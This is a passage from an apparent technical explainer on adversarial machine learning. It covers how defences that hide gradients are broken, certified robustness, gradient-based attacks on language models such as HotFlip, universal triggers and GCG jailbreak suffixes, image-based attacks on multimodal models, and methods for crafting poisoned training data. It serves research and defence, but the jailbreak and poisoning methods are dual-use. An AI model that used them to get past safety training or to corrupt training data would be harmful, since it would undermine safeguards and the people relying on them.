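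One defence replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. Its designers reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, or 80% with adversarial training added. By treating each jump from zero to one as a smooth ramp, BPDA cut these figures to 0% and 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding scored higher than 30%. In the defence's own paper, examples transferred from another model had already reduced the 80% to 67%, which was a warning sign.

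Randomness calls for averaging. With r for the random choices, the attacker draws n of them and follows the mean gradient:

∇ₓ E[f(x, r)] ≈ (1/n) · Σⱼ ∇ₓ f(x, rⱼ)

Expectation over transformation (EOT) finds a change that works for most random draws, not just one. One defence randomly resized and padded ImageNet photographs. Its designers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and called an attack over many more random patterns computationally impossible. EOT reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even when the attackers counted a success only if the model was wrong in all ten trials.

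When a long computation makes the gradient vanish, the attacker can sometimes search over different variables. For example, if a defence replaces every image with a similar one from a generator, the attacker can search over the generator's inputs, so every candidate is already an image the generator can produce.

An attack can fail because it follows an accurate gradient of the wrong loss. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined a detector that added noise to each image and rejected the image if its logits shifted too much. PGD produced images that the model classified with unusually high confidence, which made them easy to detect. Increasing the usual loss further raised that confidence, so even a perfect optimiser could have failed. The researchers picked an ordinary image xₜ from another class and minimised ‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖²,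 where z is the list of logits, so that the altered image had the logits of a normal image with a different label. The detector's designers had claimed a detection rate of 71.4%, but it caught only 17% of these images, and none once the researchers also averaged over the noise.

### Surrogates and queries

An attacker without access to the gradient can compute one on a substitute model. The attacker usually queries the target, trains the substitute on its answers, runs a white-box attack on the substitute and submits the resulting images to the target. Once the substitute is trained, computing the attack needs no further queries. The attack works only if the two models make similar mistakes. Tramèr's group found that even two networks of the same design can differ too much if they start training from different random weights. They also found that the best transfer attacks typically succeed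 less than half the time, so a failed one is poor evidence that the target is robust.

*Fluently Lying* (2026) argues that an object detector called EMS-YOLO doesn't mask its gradients. Part of its evidence is that transferred attacks had almost no effect, while white-box attacks had a large one. This rules out one warning sign of masking, but the paper leaves query-based attacks and the full AutoAttack to future work.

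Querying the target directly avoids the need for a similar model. If the model returns a score F, the attacker can raise and lower one input value by a small amount h and see how the score responds. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, gives the formula:

∂F/∂xᵢ ≈ [F(x + h·eᵢ) − F(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here eᵢ means "change only input i". A larger step h can reveal a slope that backpropagation misses. On the rounded classifier, h = 0.01 gives an estimate of zero because both shifted values round to the same number. With h = 0.1, the two scores for the first input are 1.1 and 0.7, so the estimate is 0.4/0.2 = 2, the correct weight.

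Each estimate takes two queries per input value, so the three-input classifier needs six. In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) made the same calculation for Inception v3, whose images have 299 × 299 pixels and three colour values per pixel. One gradient for these 268,203 values takes 536,406 queries. At 20 milliseconds a query, this would take about three hours, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients. Their attack instead updates a few values at a time, starts with the most important pixels and searches over fewer variables. They found it about as effective as the white-box Carlini-Wagner attack.

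Other methods change all the values at once in random patterns and average the results. Tramèr's group used this against k-winners-take-all, a defence that keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image change which outputs are kept, so the loss jumps and its gradient is useless beyond a tiny distance. The group instead estimated the average slope over a wider area, using 20,000 random changes at each of 100 steps. Accuracy fell from a claimed 13.1% to 0%. For a version with adversarial training, it fell from 50.0% to 0.16%, so the defence had destroyed the benefit of that training.

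Researchers now use gradient-free attacks to check for masking. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) tested classifiers that compare an input with stored training examples. It used an attack called SPSA, which estimates the gradient by averaging over random changes to the input. SPSA was weaker than PGD on every type of model except the Laplace RFC, which was masking its gradient. The evidence of masking in the Laplace RFC is more convincing than the evidence against masking in the other models, since most of the tests averaged only 16 samples per estimate.

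Defenders can also mislead an attacker who relies on queries. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes a defence that consistently shifts the direction an attacker estimates from the model's scores. An attacker can remove random errors by averaging, but not a constant bias. The defence held up better than two earlier ones against both EOT and an attack designed to learn a defence's pattern. It may be useful when attackers are limited to queries, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the model's mistakes, and an attacker with a good surrogate doesn't need the model's scores.

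### Two rounds of broken defences

Athalye and colleagues tested their methods on nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), all of which claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and the other partially, within the budgets that the defenders had chosen.

| Defence | How it hid the gradient | What the attackers used | Accuracy left |
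|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding pixels as ones and zeros | Shattering | BPDA | 0% |
| Compressing, cropping or rebuilding images | Shattering, some randomness | BPDA, EOT | 0% |
| Randomly resizing and padding images | Randomness | EOT | 0% |
| Randomly switching off units | Randomness | EOT | 0% |
| Detecting inputs unusually far from their neighbours | Shattering | High-confidence examples made on the undefended model | 5% |
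| Moving each image to a more probable one nearby | Long computation | BPDA | 9% |
| Replacing each digit with one from a generator | Long computation | BPDA | 55% |

Both defences that did not mask their gradients were forms of adversarial training. One, from Mądry's group, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Athalye's group asked defenders to test with adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs after seeing the complete defence. By 2020 nearly all new defence papers did so, but Tramèr and colleagues still circumvented all thirteen of the recent defences they chose from leading conferences. Under their attacks, most of the defended models were no more accurate than an undefended model. Many defenders had reused an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defence, without working out how to change it for their own. The successful attacks needed no new techniques and were usually simpler than the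 ones in the original papers.

The conclusion by Tramèr's group that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" now looks too strong. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) searched over combinations of known techniques and beat AutoAttack on 10 of 24 defences, with similar or better results on the others. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave language-model agents the papers and code for 51 real defences and 24 simplified versions written as teaching exercises. The best agent broke 21% of the real defences. In the conference version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that a group of agents together broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the exercises. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 13% of the real defences and the newer Claude Opus 4 broke 30%, so these figures probably understate what current agents can do.

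### Purifying images with diffusion models

Some of the hardest recent defences to test use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The defender adds noise to the input, which should mask the attacker's change, then cleans the image with the diffusion model before passing it to the classifier. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the originally reported accuracy of the best-known version, DiffPure, as 70.64% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

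That test used an approximate gradient because computing the exact one through dozens of cleaning steps takes a lot of memory. *ADBM* (2024) describes several attempts to fix the evaluation, but these still computed only part of the gradient or used too few steps or random draws. When *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) combined the exact gradient with averaging, DiffPure did worse than its designers had claimed. Talluri cites 2025 work in which such defences failed against attacks with correct gradients and proper sampling, even when the classifier took a majority vote over several cleaned copies of the input.

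BPDA cannot replace the exact gradient here. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared how much different cleaning methods change ordinary images. Blurring and JPEG compression change them little, so the identity function approximates these methods well. Diffusion models change them much more, so a defence that uses one can survive BPDA simply because the approximation is poor.

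*TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% accuracy for two standard diffusion defences under the DiffBreak attack. DiffBreak makes smooth changes across the image, which the cleaning step tends to leave in place. It limits how different the image looks rather than how much each pixel changes, so the 0.0% is not a correction of the 70.64%.

### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

In June 2026, Zou, Singelée and colleagues reported in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* that training a CIFAR-10 network with reinforcement learning raised its accuracy under PGD from 5% to 56%. Ordinary training gives the network the right label. In their version, the network picks a label, at random half the time, and gets a reward of 1 if the label is right. They also trained both kinds of network with adversarial examples.

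| Six-layer network | PGD on the network itself | PGD examples from the ordinary network | Lowest AutoAttack score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 55.8% | 8.3% | 12.0% |
| Ordinary, with adversarial training | 5.0% | 9.5% | 19.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, with adversarial training | 48.6% | 30.9% | 32.4% |

For the network trained with reinforcement learning alone, the apparent extra robustness is almost entirely due to gradient masking. Images made on the ordinary network, with the same attack and budget, cut the new network's accuracy to 8.3%, so PGD run directly on the new network had failed to find errors that were there. Accuracy also fell only from 71% to 56% as the permitted length of the change grew from 0.5 to 7.0, which is another warning sign of masking. Zou and colleagues found that successive PGD gradients pointed in similar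 directions on the ordinary network (a cosine similarity of about 0.8) but tended to point slightly against each other on the new one (about −0.2), so the attack kept undoing its own progress. With a per-pixel limit of 8/255, PGD left the new network with 15.8% accuracy and the ordinary one with 13.4%.

The researchers accept that the mistakes remain and present the method as a useful addition to adversarial training. The combined network resists transferred examples and AutoAttack better than its ordinary counterpart, so some of its robustness may be real. The 48.6% figure is still too high, since examples made on the ordinary adversarially trained network reduced it to 22.6%.

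There are also reasons to distrust the tests. An undefended network of a larger design, ResNet-18, kept 46.1% accuracy against changes of length up to 7.0. Athalye's group had found that undefended CIFAR-10 networks fall to about 0% when each pixel value can change by up to 0.031, which limits the length of the whole change to 1.7. A well-tuned attack allowed about four times that length should also reduce accuracy to about 0%. AutoAttack should be a stronger test than plain PGD, but at the same limit of 7.0 it left the ordinary network with 11.6% accuracy, compared with 5.0% under PGD, so its scores may be too high as well. Zou and colleagues tested gradient, transfer and random-search attacks, but left attacks designed for their networks to future work. An obvious one to try is the averaged-slope attack that broke k-winners-take-all.

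### What a certificate guarantees

A certified defence uses a proof that no successful attack exists within a stated distance of the input, rather than a search for one, so it also covers attacks within that distance that nobody has invented yet. Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which the proof holds up to that distance.

One way to prove that an input is safe from attack is to limit how fast the model's score can change. If a change of length d can never move the score by more than K × d, an input with score s is safe up to a distance of |s|/K. For the three-input classifier, K is the length of w, √6 = 2.449, so the distance is 0.9/2.449 = 0.367, exactly the smallest successful change worked out earlier. In a deep network, multiplying the limits for all the layers gives a valid K, but it is usually so large that the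 guaranteed distance is tiny. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) kept K at 1 by building networks from operations that never increase the distance between two inputs. They scaled the design to between one and two billion weights and, for changes of length 1, improved certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8 points over earlier networks of this kind.

Randomised smoothing works with almost any classifier. The defender adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026) sets out the method, which rests on a 2019 theorem by Cohen and colleagues. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise and the winning class gets a share p of the votes, with p above one half, the answer cannot change within a length of:

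R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. With σ = 0.25, the three-input classifier outputs yes on 92.9% of noisy copies, so R = 0.25 × 1.47 = 0.367, which is again the exact distance. For deep networks the formula gives only a safe minimum. The defender must also estimate p from a sample, often of thousands of copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty. It applies to the majority vote, not to the network's output on a single image.

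The guaranteed distances are small. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists CIFAR-10 results for earlier methods, measuring distance as the sum of all the changes to an image. The best of them certified 69.8% of images for a sum of 0.5 and 29.2% for a sum of 3.0. An attacker who moves all 3,072 values by 8/255 makes a total change of about 96. LipNeXt's ImageNet result uses a length of 1, which would let an attacker turn one colour value from black to white. Spread evenly over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the same length changes each value by less than one of the 256 brightness levels. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) says that the distances certified by smoothing are typically smaller than changes people cannot see.

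The software that checks a proof can also be wrong. Talluri cites a 2025 benchmark that exposed bugs in three established programs for verifying neural networks.

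## Why gradients are a weaker guide when the input is text

PGD works on images because a pixel can become slightly brighter and the result is still an image. A language model, however, reads text as a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words or single characters) from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can replace one token with another but can't move a token part of the way towards another.

The model first looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers that the later layers process, so backpropagation can still compute an input gradient with respect to those numbers. But the embeddings of real tokens are isolated points, so a small step away from one almost always ends at a point that belongs to no token.

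A model with four tokens and two-number embeddings is enough to show the difficulty. The current token has the embedding (1, 0), and the possible replacements are A at (3, 0), B at (1.5, 0.5) and C at (0, 1). For an embedding (a, b), the model computes the score:

s = (a − 2)² − b

It then applies the logistic function and answers yes if the score is above zero. The right answer is yes. The current token gives a score of 1, a probability of 0.731 and a loss of 0.313. The loss changes with the score at a rate of 0.731 − 1 = −0.269, and the score changes with a and b at rates of −2 and −1, so the gradient at the embedding is (0.538, 0.269).

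Adding half of this gradient to the embedding gives (1.27, 0.13). The nearest real token is still the original one, so rounding to a token undoes the step. A longer step would reach another token, but the gradient may be quite different there. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) tried taking a step and then moving to the nearest token. This converged more slowly than estimating the effect of each whole swap, the method that most later attacks have built on.

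Text also has no obvious perturbation budget. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of inserting the single word "not", which can reverse a sentence's meaning. Researchers therefore limit the number of changes, require replacements with similar meanings, or let the attacker add a separate piece of text but leave the rest alone. An attacker who uses gradient matching to write contaminated training text also has to produce real tokens.

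### HotFlip's estimate

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used the gradient to compare complete swaps. Let e be the embedding of the current token, e′ the embedding of a candidate and g the gradient of the loss at e. The same approximation that leads to FGSM gives:

L(e′) ≈ L(e) + g · (e′ − e)

The dot product g · (e′ − e) is the same sum of each gradient times its change, and it estimates how much the swap will change the loss.

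HotFlip writes the same estimate in terms of one-hot vectors, which have a 1 for the token in use and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. Multiplying a one-hot vector by the embedding table gives the token's embedding, so looking up a token becomes an operation with a derivative. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to token j's entry is g · eⱼ. Swapping token i for token j lowers i's entry from 1 to 0 and raises j's from 0 to 1, so the estimated change is g · eⱼ − g · eᵢ, as before. The second term is the same for every candidate at that position, so the attacker can rank the whole vocabulary by g · eⱼ alone. *CamoDocs* (2026), which describes documents crafted to mislead language models that retrieve text, still uses this ranking.

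A 200-character text with a 70-character alphabet has 13,800 possible single-character swaps, and testing each one takes a separate run of the model. HotFlip estimates the effects of all of them from one forward and one backward pass.

But a swap is a large jump, and the gradient describes only the slope at the starting point. In the four-token model, the estimate puts the candidates in the wrong order:

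| Candidate | Change in embedding | Estimated change in loss | True change in loss | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | +1.08 | 0.00 | Yes |
| B | (0.5, 0.5) | +0.40 | +0.51 | No |
| C | (−1, 1) | −0.27 | −0.26 | Yes |

Token A ranks best by the gradient estimate, but choosing it leaves the score unchanged. The score falls as a rises from 1 to 2, then returns to its old value as a rises from 2 to 3, and the gradient at a = 1 doesn't reflect that later rise. Only token B fools the model. An attacker who trusted the estimate would choose A, but running the model on the top two candidates would show that B works.

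HotFlip worked well against a classifier that read news stories one character at a time and sorted them into four topics. The attack could change up to 10% of the characters and combined several swaps using beam search, which keeps the few best partial solutions at each stage. It fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the stories, even when Ebrahimi and colleagues counted only wrong answers given with at least 90% confidence. The changes had little effect on human readers, whose median accuracy was 87.5% on the original stories and 85.7% on the altered ones.

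Swapping whole words was harder. Ebrahimi and colleagues fooled a film-review classifier on only 41 reviews, or 2% of those it had classified correctly. They allowed one or two swaps per review, and each new word had to be the same part of speech as the original and have a similar embedding. These strict limits, meant to preserve meaning, caused much of the difficulty, so the 2% isn't a fair measure of the gradient estimate's accuracy.

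The defence experiment is better evidence that points between tokens differ from real text. The character attack succeeded on 98.2% of stories against the ordinary classifier. Training the classifier with noise added to its embeddings in the most harmful direction reduced the attack's success rate only to 87.4%, while training on real character swaps reduced it to 69.3%.

### Shortlisting by gradient, choosing by loss

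Later attacks mostly use the estimate to shortlist swaps. They then run the model on each one, measure the true loss and keep the best swap.

Wallace and colleagues used this to find universal triggers, short sequences of tokens that push a model towards a chosen answer when added to any input. They used the gradient, averaged over a batch of examples, to shortlist replacements for each token in the trigger, then scored the replacements by their true loss on the batch. Testing more of the shortlist made the attack much stronger, which suggests that the top-ranked swap is often not the best. One three-word trigger lowered a classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. The attacker needs the gradient only during the search, and anyone can use the finished trigger. Triggers also transferred to models that were not used in the search.

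Some of these triggers were easy to find without a gradient. In one task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A single added word could make the model miss nearly every case in which the second sentence followed. Wallace and colleagues also tried three words chosen only because they were common in the training set's contradictions, and each left the model with less than 4% accuracy on the same cases. The gradient helped more in question answering, where triggers assembled from word statistics did little better than inserting the attacker's chosen answer alone. There, the gradient search reached success rates of nearly 50% for three of the four question types.

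Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Andy Zou's group introduced in 2023, applied the approach to chat models. The attacker adds a block of text to a request and searches for tokens that make a chosen response more likely, including one that the model's safety training should prevent. GCG computes the gradient for every position in the block, shortlists promising tokens for each position and randomly picks a set of single-token swaps from these lists. It runs the model on each swap, keeps the one with the lowest loss for the chosen response and repeats.

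Checking the candidates takes the most compute. GCG normally tests 512 at every step because, as *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024) explains, the gradient does not accurately estimate the loss after a swap. The gradient doesn't have to be exact, because each candidate is checked against the true loss. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the gradient with a guess from a separate predictor, which uses the model's internal values from the forward pass, and still makes the final choice by the true loss.

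Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, measured how informative the shortlist is. They were looking for text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to learn what the feature represents rather than to attack the model. For 50 features, they drew replacement tokens from the 1,024 with the best gradient estimates and recorded which ones increased the activation. The improvements were spread almost evenly over the list, whereas accurate estimates would have concentrated them at the top. The top ranks did, however, account for more than their share of the total gain.

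When the researchers instead sampled from the entire vocabulary, tokens with better estimates did produce more of the improvements. So the gradient can help narrow a huge vocabulary down to a thousand or so tokens, but it is much less useful for choosing between those tokens. Among tokens that were likely at a given position according to the language model, many of the helpful ones ranked near the bottom by gradient, and these were mostly punctuation and formatting.

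GCG's results also varied from run to run. When Cardoso and colleagues repeated it from the same starting text, the final activations typically differed by about a fifth of the highest activation found in ordinary text. Their method begins with a gradient-free beam search, then mixes swaps chosen using gradients with swaps to which the language model assigns high probability. It beat GCG on 70.4% of 486 features.

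### Optimising probabilities instead of tokens

Another approach is to make the problem continuous, optimise it with ordinary gradient descent and convert the answer back into text. In the attack by Guo and colleagues, called GBDA, each position holds a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The model receives the average of the token embeddings, weighted by those probabilities:

e(π) = π₁e₁ + π₂e₂ + … + πₙeₙ

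Small changes in the probabilities give small changes in this average, so the gradient can guide adjustments to the probabilities. The researchers also added terms to the loss that rewarded fluency and closeness in meaning to the original text. After the optimisation, they generated texts by drawing tokens at random according to the probabilities until one of the texts fooled the model.

GBDA outperformed gradient-free search on text classifiers. The strongest earlier attack, which only queried the model, reduced one classifier's accuracy on news stories to 10.6%. GBDA reduced it to 2.5% and preserved more of the stories' meaning.

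Its weakness is that a mixture may succeed even when no single token in it does. In the four-token model, an equal mixture of the current token and A has the embedding (2, 0) and a score of zero, which raises the loss from 0.313 to 0.693. Either token alone gives a loss of 0.313, so the gain disappears when the attacker has to choose one. *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (2026) describes the general problem for a common estimator. The estimator uses the loss of the average input in place of the average loss over real inputs, so its gradient is biased unless the loss is linear. GBDA adds randomness that pushes its mixtures towards single tokens, but Guo and colleagues found that some sampled texts could still fail after the optimisation had succeeded.

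Early relaxations of this kind had little success against safety-trained chat models. *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024) describes one that matched GCG at up to ten times the speed by limiting how far the probabilities could spread over many tokens.

### Gradient search against other searches

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions called gradient attacks on text "still unreliable" and generally recommended methods that work directly on the text.

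*TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) contains the most careful comparison since then. Published results for these methods are hard to compare because each paper uses its own models, losses and computing budgets. *TROPT* tested 14 methods on the same task and the same four open models, with the same cap on computing, and ranked them by the lowest loss they reached. A difference of more than 1.48 in average rank was statistically significant.

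| Method | How it chooses swaps to test | Average rank out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| PAL | Gradient, with small changes to GCG's sampling | About 3 |
| MAC | Gradient, averaged over recent steps | About 3.5 |
| GCG | Gradient | About 4.5 |
| RAL | As PAL, but with random numbers in place of the gradient | About 5 |

The gradient does help, since PAL ranked about two places above RAL, which is otherwise similar. But RAL roughly matched GCG without using a gradient, so a better way of sampling candidates can make up for not having one. HotFlip came last by a clear margin, and GBDA was among the weaker methods. The ranking was similar when Ben-Tov and Sharif scored the model's responses instead of the loss, and when they attacked models used for document search.

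The gradient was less helpful on a different problem in *P(Yes)* (Stambler, October 2026), which searched for the set of answers to a puzzle or form that a language model rated most likely to be correct. Choosing changes by gradient solved more tasks than choosing them at random in two of four tests and fewer in the other two, and it took 2.1 to 4.0 times as long. Relaxing the answers into mixtures also did worse than direct search in all four tests, although that comparison counted the answers checked and left out some of the computing. Each blank on the forms had at most ten options, so a shortlist could save little work. A vocabulary of many thousands of tokens leaves more options for the gradient to narrow down.

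None of this overturns the 2025 judgement, because Ben-Tov and Sharif left out some of the methods that Nasr and colleagues preferred, in which a language model writes the candidates or learns to write them by reinforcement learning. Gradient-based methods may still have room to improve, though. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents started from a refined version of GCG and designed search methods that beat all 33 existing ones they had been given.

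### Images as a continuous way in

Many language models now also accept images, which an attacker can change in small steps, unlike text. Typically, an encoder turns patches of the image into vectors, which go through the same layers as the token embeddings. These vectors don't have to match any token's embedding. In the four-token model, an image that produced the vector (2, 0.5) would lower the score to −0.5, which no token can do.

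The attacker can define the loss on the text the model writes, backpropagate it through the language model and the encoder to the pixels, and run PGD as if attacking an image classifier. Pixel values have only 256 levels, but these are close enough together for a gradient step to remain useful after rounding. With ε = 8/255, a colour value can take up to 17 levels, and a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such values to adjust. An attacker limited to a few dozen tokens has far fewer adjustments to make and can't change a token gradually.

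A model that withstands gradient search over its text input may therefore be vulnerable through its image input. The attacker still needs white-box access or a good surrogate. Some models replace each image patch with the nearest entry from a fixed list before processing it, which makes the input discrete again. Like rounding, this step blocks the gradient, but an attacker can try to get past it with BPDA.

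## Crafting training data by differentiating through the training process

To craft a poison (a contaminated training example), the attacker has to work out how changing the example would alter the weights that training produces. The attacker can't follow a finished model's gradient, because a contamination attack takes place before the model is finished.

### One optimisation problem inside another

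With C for the clean training data and P for the poisons, the attacker's problem is:

choose P to maximise A(w\*), where w\* = the weights w that minimise L(C and P together, w)

Researchers call this a bilevel problem. The inner problem, finding w\*, is ordinary training. A is the attacker's objective, measured on the trained model. To degrade the model overall, an attacker can set A to the model's average loss on a validation set, which is clean examples kept out of training. To make the model label one photograph of a bird as a dog, an attacker can set A to the negative of the loss for the label "dog" on that photograph.

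The outer problem looks like a job for PGD, applied to the poison's pixels. But if the weights stay fixed, the gradient of A with respect to those pixels is zero, since altering a training image has no effect on how a finished network classifies a different image. A poison acts only through the weights it helps to produce. With x for the poison's input values, the chain rule gives:

dA/dx = (∂A/∂w) · (dw\*/dx)

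The first factor is a normal weight gradient, which takes one backward pass. The second is the rate at which the outcome of an entire training run changes as one training example changes. Measuring it directly would mean changing each input value slightly and retraining each time. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so updating one poisoned image once would take 3,072 training runs.

### What the inverse Hessian does

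Calculus gives a shortcut when training ends exactly at a minimum. There the weight gradient is zero, and it must still be zero after the poison changes and the model is at its new minimum. Changing the poison disturbs the weight gradient at a rate of ∂²L/∂w∂x, and the weights have to move enough to cancel the disturbance:

∂²L/∂w∂x + H · dw\*/dx = 0

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. It records how fast the weight gradient changes as the weights move. The implicit function theorem guarantees that the minimum moves smoothly in this way as long as H has an inverse. Solving for dw\*/dx and substituting it into the chain rule gives the gradient the attacker needs:

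dA/dx = −(∂A/∂w) · H⁻¹ · (∂²L/∂w∂x)

A model with one weight shows all three factors. It predicts y as w times x, and its training loss is the sum of ½(wx − y)² over the examples. The clean examples are (1, 1) and (2, 2), which w = 1 fits perfectly. The attacker wants to raise the loss on a clean validation example, (3, 3), and adds the poison (1, 0), which lowers the best weight to 5/6, or about 0.833.

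The Hessian is the sum of the squared inputs, 1 + 4 + 1 = 6. The mixed derivative for the poison is 2wx − y = 1.667, so the trained weight changes by −1.667/6 = −0.278 per unit increase in the poison's input. The derivative of the validation loss with respect to the weight is −1.5. Its derivative with respect to the poison's input is therefore −1.5 × −0.278 = 0.417, which is positive, so the attacker should increase the input. Moving it from 1 to 1.1 and retraining raises the validation loss from 0.125 to 0.171, an increase of 0.046, compared with the 0.042 estimated from the gradient.

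The inverse Hessian accounts for how strongly the other training data holds the weight in place. If the training set contained ten copies of each clean example, H would be 51 instead of 6, and the trained weight would respond to the poison at a rate of only −0.038. With many weights, the resistance depends on the direction in which the poison pushes them. A poison does the most damage when moving the weights in that direction barely affects the loss on the other examples.

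H⁻¹ is very hard to compute for a deep network. A network with p weights has a Hessian with p² entries, and inverting it takes on the order of p³ operations. One small digit classifier from a 2017 experiment has about 450,000 weights, so its Hessian would have about 200 billion entries and fill about 800 gigabytes. The formula may also not apply, because engineers usually stop training a deep network before it reaches an exact minimum, and because a loss that is flat in some direction has a Hessian with no inverse.

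### Exact and approximate solutions

Support vector machines avoid most of this computation because every local minimum of their training problem is a global minimum, and the solution depends on a limited set of training examples, the support vectors. The 2012 attack by Biggio and colleagues had to invert only a matrix with one row for each support vector exactly on the classifier's margin, plus one extra row. With 100 training examples, the matrix has about a hundred rows at most.

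The resulting gradient is exact only while the same examples remain support vectors, so the researchers moved the poisoned example in small steps and updated the trained classifier after each one. They started from a mislabelled copy of a digit, such as a 7 labelled 1, and the attack gradually straightened the 7 until it looked more like a 1. One such example caused the jump in error to 15–20% described earlier. The attacker in that test knew the whole training set, which the researchers called generally unrealistic.

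Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied the same formula to neural networks without ever writing out the Hessian. An influence function, a tool from statistics, estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more or had slightly different values. The estimate needs H⁻¹ multiplied by one vector, not the whole of H⁻¹. Multiplying H itself by a vector z is cheap, because the result is the change in the weight gradient after a small move along z:

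H · z ≈ [∇L(w + hz) − ∇L(w)] / h

An iterative solver can then find the vector that gives ∂A/∂w when multiplied by H, using only such products. The attacker does this once for each image to be misclassified and reuses the vector for every training image.

Koh and Liang attacked a version of Inception v3 that they had adapted to tell dogs from fish using 1,800 training images. It classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. For each of those 591 images, they looked for changes to the training set that would make the retrained network misclassify it.

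| Training images altered | Share of the training set | Test images flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06% | 57% |
| 2 | 0.11% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.56% | All but one |

The setting favoured the attacker. Training changed only the network's top layer, which made the problem equivalent to logistic regression, where the formula's assumptions hold. The changes to the images were also too small to alter any pixel's stored value on the usual 256-level scale, so they were invisible, but saving the poisoned images as ordinary image files would erase them. They worked because the frozen layers amplified them. The altered images moved by less than 1% of the typical distance from their class average when measured in pixels, but by about the whole of that distance when measured in the features that the top layer received.

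The estimates become less certain when every layer trains. Koh and Liang tested them on a digit-recognition network that had not reached a minimum, adding a constant to the Hessian to make it invertible. The predicted effects of removing training examples had a correlation of 0.86 with the real ones, but the network had only 2,616 weights. *Small edits, large models* (2026) describes influence functions as requiring too much computation to run on large language models.

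Defenders can use the same calculation to look for poisoned training data. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) estimates how much each training example affects a text-summarising model's loss on 1,000 clean documents, then passes the most influential examples to a second filter.

### Running training in reverse

Another approach applies the chain rule to each step of gradient descent, so it doesn't need to assume that training reaches a minimum. At each step, a change in the poison x shifts the weights by −η · ∂²L/∂w∂x per unit of change. Each later step multiplies that shift by (1 − ηH), where 1 is the identity matrix if there are many weights. Adding up what remains of these shifts at the end of training gives dw/dx for the weights that training produced.

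In the one-weight model, training from w = 0 with η = 0.1 gives weights of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.78, converging to 0.833. Each step reduces the effect of earlier steps to 40% of its previous size. The derivative is −0.100 after two steps, −0.228 after four and −0.275 after eight, which is within 1% of the exact value, −0.278. The attacker can therefore stop training early and still get an accurate gradient, at least for a problem this simple.

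Backpropagating through training requires the weights from every step, in reverse order, and storing them takes too much memory for a large network. In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) instead recomputed the weights by running training backwards. Starting from the final weights, their algorithm estimates the last training update, undoes it to recover the previous weights, updates the gradient for the poisoned data, and repeats.

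The reversal is approximate because the algorithm uses the gradient at the later weights, whereas training used the gradient at the earlier ones. In the one-weight model, undoing the step from 0.5 to 0.7 gives 0.62 instead of 0.5. The error shrinks with the step size. With η = 0.01, the reversed step gives 0.501.

The researchers tested the attack with small training sets and mostly simple models. The spam filters trained on 100 emails and the digit classifiers on 1,000 images.

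| Task | Model | Poison share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filtering | Linear models | 15% | Error rises to as much as 30% |
| Spam filtering | Network with 10 hidden units | 15% | Error rises to as much as 25% |
| Recognising ten digits | Logistic regression | Under 6% | Error almost doubles |
| Making 8s look like 3s to the model | Logistic regression | Under 4% | Error on 8s rises from about 20% to 50% |
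| Telling 1, 5 and 6 apart | Logistic regression | Under 1% | Error rises from 2% to 4.3% |
| Telling 1, 5 and 6 apart | Deep network, about 450,000 weights | Under 1% | No significant change |

The researchers suggested that deep networks might be more resistant to contamination. They based this on one small experiment with ten poisons, so the result could equally have meant that the attack was bad at finding effective poisons. Later attacks support the second explanation.

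### Unrolling two steps on many models

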